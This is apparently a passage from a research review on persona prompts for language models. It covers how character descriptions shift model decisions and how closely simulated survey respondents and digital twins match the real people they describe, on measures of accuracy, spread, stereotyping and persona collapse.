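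Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. Rules for an autocratic chair, such as deciding quickly and dismissing objections, raised this to 93%. Rules for an avoidant chair, such as seeking more evidence and preferring not to operate, lowered it to 2%. Instruction-following alone can explain both changes.

The other prompts described only traits and motives, such as "You are anxious by temperament", and didn't mention treatments, tests or the patient's family. They still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one, so the chairs chose to operate immediately in roughly 78% and 15% of runs, respectively. The avoidant chair also ordered extra tests. These results are good evidence that a description of character can affect decisions it doesn't specify. However, the model had to infer fairly little, because the descriptions covered how each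 chair made decisions, including the autocratic chair's tendency to stop weighing further evidence.

The traits also did not produce some of the behaviour Bai and colleagues expected. The autocratic chair didn't ignore warning signs or abandon backup plans, and the avoidant chair didn't pass the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may prevent such behaviour. If so, a model might correctly infer a careless or evasive character and still not act like one. The personas mostly changed the timing of surgery, which the chair still planned in at least 88% of decisions.

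A persona can affect a sequence of smaller choices too. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) asked a model to shop for headphones on behalf of a consumer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. The consumer profiles were written to suggest maximum prices from $50 to $500 without stating them. A separate model read the conversation with the seller and estimated what the buyer would pay. On average, its estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar in the intended maximum. When the prompt gave the shopping model an exact budget to keep secret, the estimate rose by only $0.21 per extra dollar.

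The estimates remained nearly as good after Alavi and Nozari removed jobs, possessions and financial terms from the conversations, with a rise of $0.93 per dollar. Other details, such as which features the shopper asked about, must have carried the information. But the model that made the estimates may have learned the same associations as the shopper model. If both associate consultants with expensive headphones, the estimates will be accurate even if real consultants buy cheap ones. The analysis also covered only the conversations, so it doesn't show that the profiles changed what the shopper model bought.

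A persona that changes a model's actions in one situation may not do so in another. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, created three games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each, a model could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. They gave three models ten personas that described how they preferred to learn, such as through conversation. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did, apparently because the models followed each genre's conventions. The models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computing game and ran the most tests in the detective game.

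Personas still mattered within each game. A program trained to identify the persona from the model's actions was right 31.9% of the time within the same game, compared with 10% for guessing. Across games, its accuracy fell to 10.4%. Some dependence on the situation is realistic, since a sociable person will also talk more at a hospital than at a computer. The size of the gap also depends on the researchers' choices, because three very different stories will explain more of the behaviour than ten similar styles of learning. But if the personas were stable characters, the program should have recognised them across games more often than chance.

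The personas that did carry over tended to have descriptions containing words that matched an available action, although one of the most consistent, which skimmed and trusted first impressions, had a description that named none of the actions. A persona that preferred "conversation" and "discussion" generally talked more than others in every game. When Wang and colleagues rewrote its description without those words, the consistency of its behaviour across games fell by 95%. This suggests that the model had linked a word to an action instead of inferring a sociable character. However, the new description was also much harder to understand, with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making" and "intersubjective knowledge construction". A plainer rewrite, such as "likes to find things out from other people", would be a better test. If the model still talked more in every game, it would have worked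 out the action from the character instead of from a matching word.

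## Whether prompted personas match the people they describe

A persona prompt can have a strong effect that carries over to new questions and still produce answers that don match those of the people it describes. Suppose 60% of rural voters support a new road tax, and adding "rural voter" to a model's prompt raises the share of its answers supporting the tax from 50% to 95%. The prompt has a large effect, but the resulting figure is 35 points too high. Testing a persona's accuracy therefore requires answers from the people it represents.

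### What a simulation can get right

A simulation can match a group's average answer but not its spread. Suppose ten rural voters rate the tax from 1 to 5. Four choose 1, two choose 3 and four choose 5. Of ten simulated voters, one chooses 2, eight choose 3 and one chooses 4. Both averages are 3, but the standard deviation is 1.79 for the people and 0.45 for the simulation. Anyone relying on the simulation would think nobody felt strongly about the tax, when eight of the ten people did.

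A simulation could match both the average and the spread but still get individuals wrong, by assigning the ten real answers to the wrong voters. It could also misjudge which group likes the tax more. If urban voters average 3.4 and rural voters 3.0, and the groups are the same size, a simulation that swaps these figures still gets the overall average right.

### Votes, opinions and short descriptions

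The early case for simulation came from American elections. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real survey respondents and measured how likely it was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They called this silicon sampling. With V for the vote and B for a person's background, the method estimates

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B).

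The backgrounds come from a representative survey because the people who write on the internet are not representative. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability that someone with background B votes V.

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories describing real survey respondents and used it to predict how each person voted. The average probability it gave to a Republican vote was 39.1% for 2012, 43.2% for 2016 and 47.2% for 2020, compared with actual Republican shares among the respondents of 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. When they counted the likelier candidate as each simulated person's vote, it matched the real person's vote 85% to 89% of the time. The 2020 result can't come from memory, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories stated each person's party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and only 53% to 62%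 for independents who leaned towards neither party. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a much poorer match on a wider range of opinions. They compared nine models with the answers of 60 American groups to 1,498 survey questions. Their score was

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

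where N is the number of answer options and W is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The simulated rural voters above would score only 0.65, despite having the right average.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, without a persona, every model they tested was further from the general public's opinions than any of the 60 groups they studied was. They then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models matched the groups' opinions slightly better, but they still matched some groups better than others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates.

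The two experiments disagree partly because they scored answers differently. If 60% of a group prefers one candidate, a model might give that candidate 99%. It is not penalised when only the more likely candidate counts, but the alignment score penalises it heavily. The models in both experiments are now very old, but the difference in scoring still matters for newer ones.

Votes are also unusually predictable. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers could be explained by their recorded characteristics, which included demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. These characteristics explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 presidential election, but at most 10.6% in any of ten datasets where people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness.

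This limits any simulator, however good the model. If a description explains 10% of the variance, the best linear predictions from the description alone correlate with people's answers at 0.32, the square root of 0.1. For the 2012 vote, the limit is 0.85. A simulator could do somewhat better by using combinations of characteristics, which the regression ignored, but it can't distinguish people with the same description. To match the spread of people's answers, it also has to vary its own randomly in the right proportions. If it always gave the most likely answer, everyone with the same description would answer identically.

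On survey questions of varying predictability, a 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that regression could explain. In that test, the model's errors came mostly from information missing from the prompt.

### Interviews with a thousand people

A longer description should therefore help. Park, Zou and colleagues first tested this in 2024. They have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered questionnaires, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were.

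The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They withheld the answers to those questions and removed questions that closely overlapped with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
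| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, the model was only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer to every question. It may have adjusted its answers to each person's age, race and party, but this hardly improved its predictions. The interview added nine points. Most of this gain came from what people said rather than how they spoke, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews still gave 68.7% accuracy. Some of the gain required no inference about character, because the interviews directly contained the answers to about one question in ten. For another four in ten, they gave the model a basis for working out the answer. For example, a full-time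 student probably has no workplace supervisor.

Researchers often divide such scores by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make simulations look more accurate than they are. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the first version of this research reported 85% on that scale for simulations based on interviews and about 70% for those based on demographics. With the newer figures, always choosing the most common answer would score 75%, and the best simulation would score 92%.

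Rich descriptions also brought the spread of simulated answers closer to that of real people's answers. The standard deviation rose from 70% of the human figure with demographics to 87% with interviews and surveys. The richly described personas were still more ideologically consistent than the participants. Their attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.26 for the participants and 0.57 for the demographic personas.

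The extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. As in the experiments on personality and behaviour, people's accounts of themselves helped the model predict their other self-reports much more than their actions.

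### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model prompted with detailed information about a real person to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building such twins, containing 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited those people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. They gave the same questions to each person's twin, usually GPT-4.1 with the person's full record in its prompt, and compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes.

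Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measured whether people who scored higher than others on an outcome also had higher-scoring twins.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
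| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which covers predicting personality from people's writing, similarly concludes that a low average error isn't enough to show that a model has captured an individual.

The full record improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no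 personal information than to their human counterparts' answers.

By contrast, Park and colleagues found that their simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73% of the time) than with a simulation given no information about the person (64%). A better model may partly explain the difference, although Peng and colleagues found no large improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The questions probably matter more. An interview about someone's life and opinions is closely related to the questions in the General Social Survey, whereas answers to personality tests may reveal little about how someone would judge a new product or a hiring algorithm.

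### Responsive models and the order of groups

Separately from their work on how persona effects carry over, Zhou and colleagues tested whether it is sensible to choose the model whose answers change most with the persona. They took survey questions with two possible answers from Santurkar and colleagues' dataset and compared versions of the same model before and after post-training. For each version, they measured how much its answers differed between groups, such as men and women, and how well its probabilities matched the real groups' answers.

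In six of eight comparisons, the more responsive version was the worse match for people's real answers. At the largest gap, 1.41 nats, it gave those answers, on a geometric average, about a quarter of the probability that the better version did. But the more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so responsiveness itself may not be the cause.

Overconfidence explains most of the more responsive version's extra error. Temperature calibration reduces overconfidence by dividing all of a model's log odds by one number, chosen to fit human answers to other questions. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for older people and 98% for younger people, dividing the log odds by 10 changes these to 61% and 60%. After Zhou and colleagues calibrated each version, the more responsive one was at most 0.005 nats worse than the other.

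But if younger people actually say "Yes" more often, the calibrated model still gets the order of the groups wrong, because dividing by a positive number can't change it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 141 clear differences between groups, such as people who attend religious services often and those who don't. They found the differences in one half of the survey respondents and checked them in the other half, where 95% went in the same direction. The post-trained models got the direction right for only 57% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Base models did about as badly, so post-training did not create the problem.

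These were small models, and larger ones may do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 got the direction of group differences right 83% and 81% of the time after seeing some examples. That study used different questions and groups, so model size may not explain the whole improvement. A conventional statistical model based on demographics reached 77%, so the language models' advantage was fairly small.

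### Stereotypes and persona collapse

Researchers criticise language models for both flattening and stereotyping groups. These criticisms are compatible if flattening means losing the variety within a group and stereotyping means exaggerating the differences between groups. If every simulated rural voter opposes a tax and every simulated urban voter supports it, the model has done both. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports evidence of flattening from a comparison of four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities.

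*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured stereotyping by how much of the variation in answers a single characteristic explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models. They explained 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model. Together with Hu and Collier's figures, these results show that a model can rely too much on a description as well as too little. If a characteristic explains little about people, a simulator that relies on it heavily will be wrong about most of them.

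In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a whole simulated population. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, hobbies and appearance, and had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. They call it persona collapse when different personas give answers that are too alike.

One measure, coverage, is the share of real people whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated person. It treats each real person's 44 answers as a point in space and draws a sphere around it, just large enough to reach a set number of the nearest other real people. A simulated person counts as close if they fall inside the sphere. Coverage ranged from 0.80 for Qwen3-4B to 0.06 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play. Another role-play model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time.

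A population with good coverage could still vary differently from people. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that people's answers varied along about 14 independent dimensions, compared with only 7 for Qwen3-4B. MiniMax-M2-Her had 22, but most of its variation lay outside the human range. Adding more personas barely helped, because the new ones gave much the same answers as the old.

The 1,144 personas did not describe the human participants, which could explain some of the mismatch but not all of it. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants in the digital twin dataset, its answers still fell into separate clusters, while the participants' own answers were spread fairly evenly.

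The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them. The prompts assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between high and low personas was 13.7 times the typical spread within each group. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, but that comparison is too harsh because those groups weren't selected for high or low scores. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 on the same measure, which is still far below 13.7.

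On 131 moral questions, by contrast, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any of these models' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found almost the reverse, with models stereotyping personas by their politics. The questions and models were different, and politics was only one of 26 attributes in these prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that an attribute has much less effect in a full profile than by itself, which may explain part of the difference. A longer description could therefore reduce stereotyping without making a simulated person more realistic.

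None of these eight models was a general-purpose frontier model, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from the newer GPT-5.4 still differ meaningfully from human ones. Pew Research Center, which runs the surveys behind Santurkar and colleagues' dataset, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

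### Calibration and rough uses

Defenders of simulation reply that researchers can correct many of these errors with some human data. Zhou and colleagues needed only 32 questions with known group answers to get nearly all the benefit of calibration. Fine-tuning can also correct errors other than overconfidence. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. The trained model then predicted new people's answers with 75.2% accuracy from their interviews and surveys. It reached only 62.2% with demographics alone, so training on human data did not make up for having little information about each person.

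Corrections may also work less well on unfamiliar questions. The purpose-built system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on surveys of the kinds it had seen in training, but less accurate than either on new questions, where a simulation would save the most work.

Another reply is that many uses don't require a close match. Argyle and colleagues suggested using simulated respondents to try out question wordings and find relationships worth studying before paying for human participants. One of their studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3. A company choosing which products to develop may need only a rough ranking of them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which a language model reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability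 of repeating the human survey. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their digital twins was about as accurate as the average from ten people, which may be enough for a first look.

Park and colleagues simulated five experiments and ranked the effects by size roughly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. Five experiments are very few for a correlation, but the result suggests that a simulation might help researchers choose which experiment to run. It would be a poor guide to how many participants to recruit, because even with interviews and surveys, the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

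Success on published experiments may not carry over to new ones either. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. They may have reproduced the published result because it was described in the model's training data.
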